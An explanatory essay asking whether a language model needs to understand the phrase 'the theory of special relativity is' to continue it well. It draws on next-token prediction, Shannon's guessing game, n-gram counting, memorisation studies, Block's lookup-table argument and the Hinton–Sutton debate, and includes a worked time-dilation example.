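# Must a language model understand "the theory of special relativity is" to continue it well?

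## What a language model does with the phrase

Given the words "The theory of special relativity is", a large language model will write something like "a theory of space and time that Albert Einstein published in 1905". Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and their developers train them to predict text. A person who wrote this sensible continuation would probably know at least roughly what the theory is about, though a pupil can also learn such a sentence by heart. To write it, the model may have to grasp what the words mean, or regularities in a very large body of text may be enough. It is hard to decide which is right because "grasp", "regularities" and "continue well" can each mean several things.

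### Predicting the next token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes some text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. In the book's example, after "so long and thanks for", "all" gets 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. The model actually predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common English words are mostly one token each, while the German "Energieinhalt" (energy content), from the title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, takes three.

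Here are some invented probabilities for the token after "The theory of special relativity is". The last column gives the surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of the probability, in units called nats.

| Next token | Probability (invented) | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| based | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| one | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| wrong | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| purple | 0.000001 | 13.82 |

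Surprisal is zero for a token the model gave a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The average surprisal over a body of text is the loss, which training reduces. As Jurafsky and Martin describe the procedure, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position in a real text, and the training program looks up the probability of the token that actually came next. If that token was "based" and its probability was 0.2, the surprisal is 1.61. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to lower the loss, so that "based" might get 0.25 the next time, for a surprisal of 1.39. It then repeats the process for the next token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

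The loss is average surprisal, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose that half of all texts containing the phrase continue with "a" and half with "based". A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average surprisal of 0.69, while one that gives "a" 0.9 and "based" 0.1 averages 1.20. This applies to false continuations too. If a tenth of the texts continued with "wrong", the ideal model would give "wrong" 0.10 based on the phrase alone, but more if the earlier text came from a website that rejects relativity and less if it came from a textbook. "Continuing well" can therefore mean giving low surprisal to what people wrote, or producing something a knowledgeable reader would accept. Training lowers surprisal, and it produces acceptable continuations only to the extent that people wrote acceptable things.

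To produce text, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it (Douglas 2023, *Large Language Models*). If "a" has a probability of 0.40 and "theory" has a probability of 0.25 after "a", the pair has a probability of 0.10. The surprisals add, so 0.92 and 1.39 give 2.30 after rounding.

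Language models usually compute the probabilities with a transformer, a kind of neural network. It replaces each token with a long list of numbers, called a vector, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more according to Jurafsky and Martin. Within a block, an operation called attention scores the current token and each earlier one for relevance to the current position, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of their vectors to the current vector. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately. By the top of the stack, the vector at "is" can carry information from "theory", "special" and "relativity", so the model can treat this "is" differently from the one in "my sister is". The last step converts that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary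 and scales the scores into probabilities. Nothing in this design is specific to physics or meaning, so whatever the network captures of either comes from training.

### Base models and post-trained models

Training on next-word prediction alone produces a base model, whose output can seem odd as conversation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, plant breeders' rights and the weekday on which 2009 began. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin reprint, an early GPT model responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Neither output is obviously a bad prediction,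 since some web pages ramble and exercises often come in lists.

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training, and Lambert sorts the methods into three kinds: showing the model many instructions with good responses, rewarding it for responses that people prefer, and rewarding it for answers that a program can check, for instance in mathematics. Tülu 3 405B, a model made by post-training the same Llama model, responds differently to the prompt about 2006. Its reply, shown in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* on the RLHF Book site, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

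A post-trained model still emits one token at a time from a list of probabilities. But the later training has shifted those probabilities towards responses that match good examples or earn rewards, so they no longer estimate how existing text would continue. This complicates the question about relativity, which concerns prediction. Most evidence about current systems comes from post-trained models, and when one of them solves a problem in relativity, its success may come from next-word prediction, rewards for correct answers, or both. The cause of a refusal or a confused answer is just as hard to identify. Studies of base models bear on the question more directly, but the companies with the strongest systems mostly do not release their base models.

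### Shannon's guessing game

The idea that prediction draws on knowledge is much older than language models. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tried to measure how much information a letter of English carries by having people guess a passage letter by letter, telling them the right letter after each mistake. The method works, Shannon wrote, because any speaker has "implicitly, an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language". In one passage, the person guessing got 89 of 129 letters right (69 per cent), and most of the errors fell at the beginnings of words and syllables.

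In a second version, the player kept guessing until the letter was right, which took one guess for 79 of 102 letters and spaces. The text began "There is no reverse on a motorcycle". The "r" of "reverse" took 15 guesses and the "v" took 17. The "m" of "motorcycle" took seven, and the next four letters took one each. Spelling is enough to explain those four. The player might have reached "m" within seven guesses by knowing something about vehicles, or only by having a sense of which words turn up near "reverse". Shannon's phrase "statistics of the language" covers both, and the scores don't show which the player used.

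Shannon's counts of correct guesses show how much context helps. With no letters known, the best first guess is a space, which is right 18 per cent of the time, but with 100 letters known, the first guess was right 80 times in 100. From such counts Shannon calculated that a letter of English, given about 100 letters before it, carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information, or 0.42 to 0.90 nats. Players generally scored somewhat worse on scientific writing than on ordinary literary English, but they also scored worse on newspapers and poetry, so the result is only weak evidence that players need to know the subject.

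In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated Shannon's guessing game with four language models. They describe performance at the game as "essentially the objective function" of training. With 100 characters of context, the models' average surprisal was within Shannon's bounds. On web text, it kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters of context, so text from several pages back still helps predict the next letter. Identifying the topic more precisely as context grows could explain some of this decline. But Scheibner and colleagues point out that the topic would then have to constrain the wording very tightly, to less than half a bit per character.

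People are poor at predicting the next token. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) collected 18,530 guesses from 60 participants on ordinary web text. The participants named the right token 29 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Even a model with 125 million parameters, small by current standards, beat every participant. The token format put people at some disadvantage, and the gap between people and models shrank considerably on tokens that were whole words.

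*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects that Shannon's players tried to name the right letter, whereas a language model estimates a probability for every candidate. Shlegeris and colleagues had already partly addressed this objection in a second experiment, in which 54 people gave odds between two candidate tokens. People again did worse than small models.

A network of that size probably doesn't understand web pages better than the people reading them. Much of its average score must come from detailed knowledge of frequencies, such as whether writers in a given style prefer "but" or "however", which readers have little reason to learn. A low loss on its own is therefore a poor measure of understanding. Predicting a few tokens, scattered among the easy ones, may still require much more than knowledge of frequencies.

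### The physics behind the phrase

Such tokens are easy to construct. Let the text about special relativity run on until it reaches "a clock moving at 0.6 times the speed of light runs slow by a factor of". The right continuation is 1.25, and it follows from the theory's two postulates:

1. The laws of physics are the same in every inertial frame, that is, for every observer moving at constant velocity.
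2. Light in a vacuum has the same speed *c*, about 300,000 kilometres per second, in every inertial frame, however its source moves.

To see where the number comes from, imagine a clock that ticks each time a flash of light crosses the gap *L* between two mirrors. For someone travelling with the clock, a tick lasts *L*/*c*. Now let the clock fly past a second observer at speed *v*, at right angles to the line between the mirrors. While the light crosses, the far mirror moves along, so for this observer the light takes a slanted and longer path. If the crossing lasts a time *t*, the path has length *ct*, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

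(*ct*)² = *L*² + (*vt*)².

The second postulate does its work on the left-hand side, where the light still travels at *c* and gets no boost from the clock's motion. Solving for *t* gives *L*/*c* multiplied by

1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

which is the time-dilation factor. By the first postulate it holds for every kind of clock, since otherwise a traveller could detect uniform motion by comparing a light clock with a wristwatch. At 0.6*c* the factor is 1/√0.64, or 1.25: while four years pass on a spaceship's clock, five pass on Earth.

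A system might produce "1.25" by carrying out this calculation. It might also have met the figure in its training text, since textbooks often use 0.6*c* because the square root comes out evenly. At 0.37*c* the factor is about 1.076, which is less likely to appear in a textbook. Knowing the physics would clearly help in both cases. An explainer on language models from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes the general point that anyone predicting the next line of a mathematics textbook would do better if they knew some mathematics. This is a weaker claim than saying that good prediction requires understanding.

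### Three questions

Discussions of language models often run together three questions that need different kinds of answer.

- Is understanding necessary for continuing the phrase well?
- Does a given model, say Llama 3.1 405B, have it?
- What would count as having it?

If a language model must understand the phrase to continue it well, then every model that continues it well understands it, and there is no need to examine the model's internals. If understanding is not necessary, a model that continues the phrase well may or may not understand it. A single system that continued the phrase well and clearly understood nothing would refute the claim of necessity, but it would be little evidence about any other system, just as one pupil passing a relativity quiz by rote does not show that another did the same. To find out whether Llama understands the phrase, researchers have to test it on cases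 that are new to it or study what happens inside it.

Experiments cannot settle what counts as understanding, because we have to decide that before we know what they should look for. Any definition must at least distinguish understanding the phrase from understanding the theory. A newspaper editor may understand the phrase "special relativity" well enough to use it correctly for a whole career, and know that the theory is Einstein's and concerns space and time, but hardly understand the theory itself and be unable to derive the figure of 1.25 from its postulates.

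Whether a model must understand the phrase also depends on how much it has to write. Counting which words have followed the same few words in other texts may be enough to predict the single word after "is". It is harder to explain correctly why moving clocks run slow and work out the factor for an unfamiliar speed.

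## How far word statistics alone can continue the phrase

A continuation of "The theory of special relativity is" can be good by at least four standards, and some demand far more than others.

1. Fluency: the next word is one that a competent writer might put there. "A" passes and "purple" fails.
2. Matching usage: the probabilities for the next token match how often people continue the text in each way.
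3. A true paragraph: the system goes on for a hundred words or so, and what it writes is true and hangs together.
4. New questions: the system correctly answers questions that its training text does not answer.

One example of a new question is how much a clock slows when it moves at 0.28 times the speed of light. The time-dilation formula gives a factor of 1/√(1 − 0.0784) = 1/0.96, or about 1.042. If a textbook already uses this speed, 0.2837 would work instead, with a factor of about 1.043.

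Looking for the simplest mechanism that meets each standard helps show which standards require understanding. Fluency at this point in the text requires very little, since a program that always writes "a" after "is" meets that standard for this phrase and many others.

### Counting what came next

To match usage, a system needs data about usage, and the simplest way to get it is to count. An n-gram model takes the last *n* − 1 tokens of the text, finds every place where they occur in a large collection, and works out how often each token came next:

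P(next token | last *n* − 1 tokens) = count(last *n* − 1 tokens followed by that token) / count(last *n* − 1 tokens).

Here is the formula applied to the phrase, with invented counts and each word treated as one token.

| Context used | *n* | Times it occurs | Times "a" follows | Probability of "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 2 | 1,000,000,000 | 90,000,000 | 0.09 |
| relativity is | 3 | 50,000 | 12,500 | 0.25 |
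| special relativity is | 4 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 0.30 |
| The theory of special relativity is | 7 | 500 | 200 | 0.40 |

A model based on word counts predicts the next word from how often each word followed the same context in a collection of text. Given only "is", it has no information about the subject. Given "relativity is", it combines counts from sentences about special, general and linguistic relativity. Given the whole phrase, it reproduces how often each word followed that phrase in the collection. Counting is therefore enough to match usage at the next word after a common phrase, and nobody would say that a table of counts understands physics.

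As a phrase gets longer, there are fewer examples of it to count. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, as Pietsch (2026) notes in *Words as Difference Makers*. Rounding to 50,000 gives about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token sequences. Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens of training text can contain at most one in 20 billion of them. Most of the missing sequences are gibberish, but many are sensible, and the problem gets worse with each added token. Adding a dozen ordinary words to the phrase often produces a sentence that nobody has written before. Both counts are then zero, and the formula gives no answer.

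The usual remedy is backoff, which drops the earliest token and tries again with the shorter context. Backoff fails on the question about the clock. Suppose the collection contains "times the speed of light runs slow by a factor of" but never with 0.28 in front. The model drops "0.28", the one token the answer depends on, and predicts whatever followed for other speeds, perhaps 1.25 or 2. More text helps only if it contains that speed.

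### Counting over trillions of tokens

For decades, engineers rarely used an *n* above five, because the tables of counts became too big. A table of 5-grams for a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit by replacing the table with the text itself and a list of every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a given string are then neighbours in the list, so the program can count them by finding the first and last and subtracting. The index covers 5 trillion tokens. To predict a token, the program uses the longest stretch of the immediately preceding text that occurs anywhere in the collection.

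Liu and colleagues tested this on human-written documents, using 360 billion tokens of the collection. They first removed any document that overlapped heavily with the test texts, because the program could have copied the answers from it. A prediction counted as correct if the actual token got a probability above 0.5. The program predicted 47 per cent of tokens correctly, compared with 29 per cent for a 5-gram model. When the program found a match of 15 tokens or more, it was right over 75 per cent of the time.

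In the experiment by Shlegeris and colleagues, people named the next token correctly 29 per cent of the time. The texts and scoring differed, so the figures are only loosely comparable, but a program that only counts strings would probably beat most people at this task. A high average score on it therefore can't require understanding.

The program is good at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus", stock phrases such as "born in", and names that have already begun, such as "Trinity College". It is poor at predicting the first token of a name, where the writer has to know which name belongs there. When it generates text, it sometimes picks a completely irrelevant token and the text goes off course. It also gives zero probability to some tokens that do come next, which makes their surprisal infinite. A single such token makes the average surprisal infinite, so the program fails the standard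 of matching usage over any long text, even though it gets nearly half of the tokens right.

But the counts do contain information that a large neural network had not captured. When Liu and colleagues combined them with the predictions of Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, the loss on test text fell from about 1.54 to 1.44 nats per token. Since the matches improved the predictions, the neural network was evidently doing something other than looking up the longest match.

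### Do transformers count?

A transformer could still be doing something close to counting, with a cleverer choice of context. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tests how far n-gram rules can describe a transformer's predictions. Each of its 378 different rules looks at up to seven preceding tokens and keeps each one, ignores it or replaces it with a wildcard. A rule that keeps "relativity is" and puts a wildcard before it would pool the counts for "special relativity is", "general relativity is" and every other three-word string with that ending.

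Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. For each of the model's predictions on 100 unseen stories, he picked the statistical rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. After "Roxy loved to", for instance, the model and the closest rule both had "play" as the most likely token, while the story had "climb". Overall, the model and the closest rule had the same most likely token in 78 or 79 per cent of cases, depending on how Nguyen measured closeness. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68 per cent.

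These numbers are weaker evidence that transformers just count than they seem, because Nguyen chose the rule separately for each token, after seeing what the model had predicted. With 378 rules to choose from, some will agree by luck. A single fixed backoff rule agreed with the model 57 per cent of the time. The model's predictions may depend largely on selecting the right context for each one, and the study does not explain how the model does that. Nguyen says explicitly that the rules describe predictions and don't explain them, and thinks that current models go well beyond such rules, since no n-gram rule will produce a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request.

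He also found that during training, the model's predictions first moved towards rules that use only a few tokens of context, then away from them towards rules that use more. This is what one would expect if counts of short sequences were a stage in learning and not the final method. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that a transformer can represent any n-gram model, but when the probabilities are arbitrary, with no further structure to discover, it learns them less well than plain counting does. This also suggests that transformers don't simply store counts, because if they did, they should learn arbitrary probabilities best.

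### Copying a true paragraph

N-gram models write true paragraphs about relativity only by luck or by repeating existing ones. But a program that stores an encyclopedia and prints the article whose opening matches the prompt would complete the phrase truthfully and coherently without understanding anything. So the worry about language models is that they have memorised many paragraphs and reproduce them, perhaps with small changes.

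Some of what a language model writes here has to come from memory. The theory dates from 1905, and that year can't be worked out by reasoning about the physics. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) included a similar task, in which five language models had to give the birthdays of public figures. All five did far better when the name was common in text. On most of the other tasks, the frequency of the input made little or no difference. A person who knows that Einstein published in 1905 has memorised it too, so this kind of recall is not evidence for or against understanding.

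Researchers can check for verbatim copying when they have the training text. The infini-gram index counts a string and retrieves the documents that contain it, so researchers can search for the longest matches to a model's output. Liu and colleagues gave several models the first 50 tokens of a document and compared the continuations with their collection, which for some of the models was also the training text. The models' text matched the collection about as well as human writing does. When a model always chose the most likely token, the matches were longer than in human writing, and they were slightly longer for bigger models. That suggests some memorisation, but the typical output was not one long quotation.

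But such a search finds only exact strings, so a memorised explanation put in other words would pass as original. A true paragraph about special relativity is weak evidence of understanding in any case, because there are so many to draw on. The evidence gets stronger as the request gets more specific. Few writers have explained time dilation to a retired train driver without mentioning light, so a system that does it well must at least have adapted what it stored.

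*Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates the limits of storage with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12. The table has no entry for 13 × 12, but anyone who can multiply can work out that the answer is 156. A network can also switch from memorising to calculating during training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock face. It first memorised the sums in its training data, then learned a general method, and finally lost the memorised answers.

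### Questions without a stored answer

By definition, copying cannot answer a new question, but a pocket calculator can, using only arithmetic. A few lines of code could find the number before "times the speed of light", square it, subtract the result from one, take the square root and divide one by it. This gives 1.042 for 0.28, and it works just as well for 0.2837. The code fails when the question is how much shorter a moving ruler becomes, or how fast a clock must move to run slow by a factor of 1.042. Its programmer can add a rule for each of these, but someone can then ask about twins, trains or colliding particles. How demanding the standard is therefore depends on the range of new questions. A formula and a template are enough for a narrow range, but nobody has written down a list of rules that covers an open-ended one.

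A language model might have learned a general method for a kind of question, or only one that works for familiar versions. McCoy and colleagues tested this with tasks that a simple procedure always solves. In a shift cipher, for example, the writer moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the reader moves it back. Anyone who can do this for one message can do it for any other, whether or not the message makes sense. The researchers varied how probable the correct answer was as English, using sentences from news articles as the probable answers and jumbled words as the improbable ones. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, had the following results.

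| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

The errors tended to be more ordinary than the correct text. One message decoded to a sentence in which names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted".

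McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an answer given a question is proportional to how well the answer fits the question multiplied by how probable the answer is as text in general. If a model could determine the fit with certainty, every wrong answer would get a fit of zero and the general probability wouldn't matter. But the model's estimate of the fit is noisy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for the clock at 0.28*c* a model's internal calculation favours 1.042 over 1.25 by ten to one, but "1.25" is thirty times as common after "runs slow by a factor of". Then 1.25 is three times as probable as 1.042. If the calculation instead favours 1.042 by a thousand to one, 1.042 is about 33 times as probable. Word statistics and calculation can thus both contribute to the same answer, but the statistics decide it only when the calculation leaves enough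 doubt.

Models also did better on more common tasks. By convention, people in online forums shift each letter by 13 places to hide spoilers, and this shift is over 100 times as common in web text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for each of the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13), and fewer than 3 per cent for each of the other 22. In arithmetic, three of the five models did reasonably well at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but poorly at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. The second calculation is no harder, but people rarely have a reason to write it down.

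This is good evidence that GPT-4 had no reliable general method for these tasks, at least when it had to answer directly. A person who could decode a shift of 13 but not one of 12 would seem to have memorized a letter table. But McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder than others for language models. GPT-4 scored substantially higher when it wrote out its steps, although the pattern remained. Claude 3, which Anthropic released in early 2024, handled some of the rare shifts well. The study didn't test people, who also read probable sentences more easily and do better on tasks they have practised, though the researchers suspect that the effect is smaller in people.

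### Retests on later models

Later in 2024 the same group repeated part of the study with a preview of o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1's accuracy on the cipher still depended on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable. But the gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks had almost closed. o1 scored 100 per cent when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent when using the second letters.

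Scores that close to the maximum can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. On ciphers with improbable answers, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. It also used many more reasoning tokens on the rare cipher and the rare acronyms than on the common ones, even where it got nearly everything right.

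*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of GPT-4o favoring a familiar word over the correct answer. The model had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, which gives the meaningless "rakibo zlmqwe". It listed the right steps and decoded the second word correctly, but wrote the English word "ranker" instead of "rakibo".

Better instructions recover some of the lost accuracy. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) presents a method for generating instructions that give a model a strategy for a whole type of task. On shift ciphers, the method helped most with the uncommon shifts, but it didn't always help. For a shift of 10, Llama 3.1 405B improved while GPT-4o got worse, often because it misplaced "s" and "t". The improvements suggest that part of the problem was applying a procedure the model already had.

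All of these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do today. The results are still useful because most of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared from GPT-4 to o1, which suggests that a model that started out predicting text isn't permanently dependent on familiar cases. But o1's improvement may have come from rewards for correct reasoning, in which case it doesn't show what next-word prediction alone would have achieved.

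### Block's lookup table

Counting, copying and special-purpose code all fail in some cases. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine, now known as "Blockhead", that would not fail within a conversation of fixed length, though he thought it had no intelligence at all. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the paper in which he described it, argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. That view was inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

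Block's machine relies on the number of possible hour-long conversations being finite, since English has finitely many words and people can type only so much in an hour. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would reply. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" because it only ever compares strings.

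The argument has two premises:

1. The machine can reply sensibly to anything a person could type in an hour.
2. The machine has no intelligence.

The capacity to reply sensibly therefore isn't sufficient for intelligence, because how a system produces its replies also matters. By "intelligence" Block means thought or reason, but the argument carries over to understanding. The machine's list includes a conversation in which the judge asks about a clock moving at 0.28*c* and gets the answer 1.042. The machine would meet all four standards of continuing well for any text within its limit. If it understands nothing, no continuation strictly requires understanding in the system that produces it.

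The obvious objection to a lookup table is its size. A table with one entry for every possible text of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, needs 50,000²⁰ entries. That is about 10⁹⁴, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) puts the number at 10⁴⁰⁰ for conversations of 100 words, even with a vocabulary of only 10,000.

Such figures overstate the problem somewhat, since nearly all of the entries are gibberish. Shannon's estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter allows a rough correction. Twenty tokens are about 80 characters, or 48 to 104 bits, so there are about 10¹⁴ to 10³¹ (2⁴⁸ to 2¹⁰⁴) texts of that length that people might plausibly write. A large data centre could store 10¹⁴ of them. For a paragraph of 100 tokens, however, the same calculation gives 10⁷² to 10¹⁵⁶ texts, and a table covering an hour of conversation would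 be too large to store even with this kind of correction.

Existing language models are far too small to be exhaustive tables of continuations. Llama 3.1 405B has only about 4 × 10¹¹ parameters, yet it responds to almost any paragraph, so it must produce most of its continuations from something vastly smaller than a list of them. It might use a grasp of the subject or a very large collection of shortcuts, and the difference in size doesn't show which.

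The size of the lookup table doesn't refute Block's argument. He raised that objection himself, estimating 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, and replied that his machine needs to be only logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a single conceivable counterexample defeats such a claim even if nobody could build it. He added that the machine might even be physically possible if matter somewhere were infinitely divisible. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber addressed the physical question in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). He calculated from the limits on storing and transmitting information in space and time that a memorising machine could keep up a Turing test for a few seconds at most, as he reports in the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015). If Shieber is right, a long and sensible conversation is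 excellent evidence that the other party isn't a lookup table, although that conclusion relies on physics and not on the meaning of "intelligence".

One could also change the definition so that the table no longer qualifies. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* divides the logarithm (to base 2) of the number of different outputs a system can give by the number of bits it stores. A table of 1,000 answers at 10 bits each scores about 0.001, and one with a million answers at 20 bits each scores about 0.000001, so larger tables score lower. Block had already considered a similar proposal, which required an intelligent system to avoid an explosive growth in search. His reply also applies here, because a definition based on storage or search makes intelligence depend on what goes on inside the system, as he argued it does.

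The premise that the machine lacks intelligence is harder to assess. Block supports it with a story about Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Jones seems brilliant, but the brilliance belongs to the grandmasters. Similarly, the answer 1.042 is in the table because some programmer worked it out. This is persuasive, but it makes the verdict depend on the table's history. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues for excluding that history by requiring that the table not come from sentient beings acting out responses to every input. Block thinks it is logically possible for the strings to come into existence by themselves. But then no one worked out the answers, and the verdict has to rest on the idea that looking something up is too simple a process to count as thinking.

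Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, rejects that thought. He identifies cognitive properties with the way a brain's outputs depend on its inputs, regardless of the wiring in between. In his example, a workbook of enormous spreadsheets replaces a person's brain, and the body behaves exactly as before. On his view, the person still believes that voles are mammals. Someone who accepts this can say that Block's table understands relativity. But a system that only processes text wouldn't automatically count as understanding relativity, because a human brain's inputs and outputs include those of the senses and muscles.

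If Block's verdict is right, a language model does not logically need to understand the phrase to continue it well, though every machine small enough to exist might still need to.

### Two senses of pattern-matching

People who think that language models don't understand often say that the models just match statistical patterns. In a narrow sense, this means continuing text from counts of word sequences, which is all the infini-gram program does. A transformer may make many of the same predictions, but it stores no table of counts, and counts cannot supply the answer 1.042 for a speed that the counted text never mentions. That narrow description is therefore false of any model that answers a wide range of new questions.

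In a broad sense, "pattern matching" means using any regularity learned from data. Pietsch argues that language models learn general relations by a logic close to that of experiments, in which one varies a circumstance and observes whether the result changes. In texts about moving clocks, replacing "clock" with "wristwatch" doesn't change the time-dilation factor, but reducing the speed from 0.6 to 0.28 times the speed of light changes it from 1.25 to 1.042. A system that learned exactly how the factor changes with speed would have learned the time-dilation formula. A physicist who applies that formula is also matching a pattern in this broad sense, so describing a model as a pattern matcher can't show that it lacks understanding.

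Critics may mean patterns that are more general than counts but hold only for familiar wordings and numbers. Unlike the broad sense, this one could turn out false. It predicts that a model that gives a Lorentz factor of 1.25 for 0.6*c* will do much worse at 0.2837*c*, or when the question describes a muon instead of a clock, even though the physics and the difficulty of the arithmetic are the same.

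## The argument that predicting text well requires understanding

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that a real system has to understand text to continue it well, even if a conceivable lookup table might not. In Rothman's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023), a profile in The New Yorker, Hinton answers people who call chatbots glorified autocomplete. He argues that understanding the text is "the only way" to be really good at predicting the next word, so training a system to predict well forces it to understand.

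Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave a well-known example on Greenberg's podcast *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). In it, a system has read a detective novel up to the last page, where the detective is about to name the culprit. The next word is a name, and Sutskever thinks nobody can guess it without going deep into the meaning of the book.

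A physics version of this argument appears in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online resource for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A student asks a professor a question, the professor thinks in silence and then answers, and the transcript ends up on the internet. According to the resource, a system that can predict an original answer the first time it appears must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. Yudkowsky has also argued that language models are predictors, not imitators. Someone imitating a physicist can make up any answer that sounds right, but a predictor has high surprisal unless it gave a high probability to what this physicist actually wrote.

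Some examples are much weaker. A table of counts would predict "sun" after "The Earth revolves around the ...", but *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) claims that this prediction takes considerable conceptual information. The mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, gives a better example, a token missing from a proof in a geometry textbook. The surrounding paragraph makes it almost certain that the token is a symbol for a point, but doesn't show which point. A reader who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be nearly sure which point it is.

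The full argument has four premises:

1. Text reflects the processes that produced it, which include reasoning about physics.
2. The best possible predictor must reproduce what those processes compute.
3. Training brings real models close enough to the best possible predictor that they must do so too.
4. Reproducing the computation amounts to understanding.

### What text reflects

A physicist who writes that a clock moving at 0.28*c* runs slow by a factor of 1.042 has either worked the number out or copied it from someone who did. If the theory implied a different factor, physics texts would contain a different number. Sutskever was making this point when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that predicting a token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He accepted that such prediction is statistics, but said compressing the statistics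 requires knowing what about the world produces them.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, rejects this argument. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he says that people have models of the world and that language models only mimic people. A model of the world would predict what will happen, whereas a language model predicts what a person would say. These predictions can differ. On a website that rejects relativity, the most likely next sentence may be that moving clocks do not run slow.

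But what people say often depends on what happens, for instance when they report a measurement. Sutton's objection is also weaker for the clock than for most of physics. He distinguishes learning how the physical world behaves, which he thinks takes experience, from working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions. The factor of 1.042 follows from two postulates. It took experiments to show that the postulates are true, but most students also accept them from a book.

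Sutton adds that language models make no real predictions, because they don't change when something unexpected happens. Patel replies that next-token prediction is a guess followed by an update. That is true during training, when a high surprisal changes the parameters. Sutton is right that the parameters normally stay fixed once people are using the model, but his objection is then about learning after training, and the model could already have learned the physics by that point.

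The statistician Andrew Gelman has a different doubt, about how people produce text. In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023), he writes that he does a lot of autocomplete himself. In research meetings, someone describes a problem, it reminds him of a related one, and he talks about that. His responses are fluent and often useful, but he calls them shallow and associative. Occasionally he gets stuck or has a new idea and has to concentrate and reason step by step, which feels as different from his usual responses as running does from jogging. If much of what people say comes from association, a system could predict much of it by association too.

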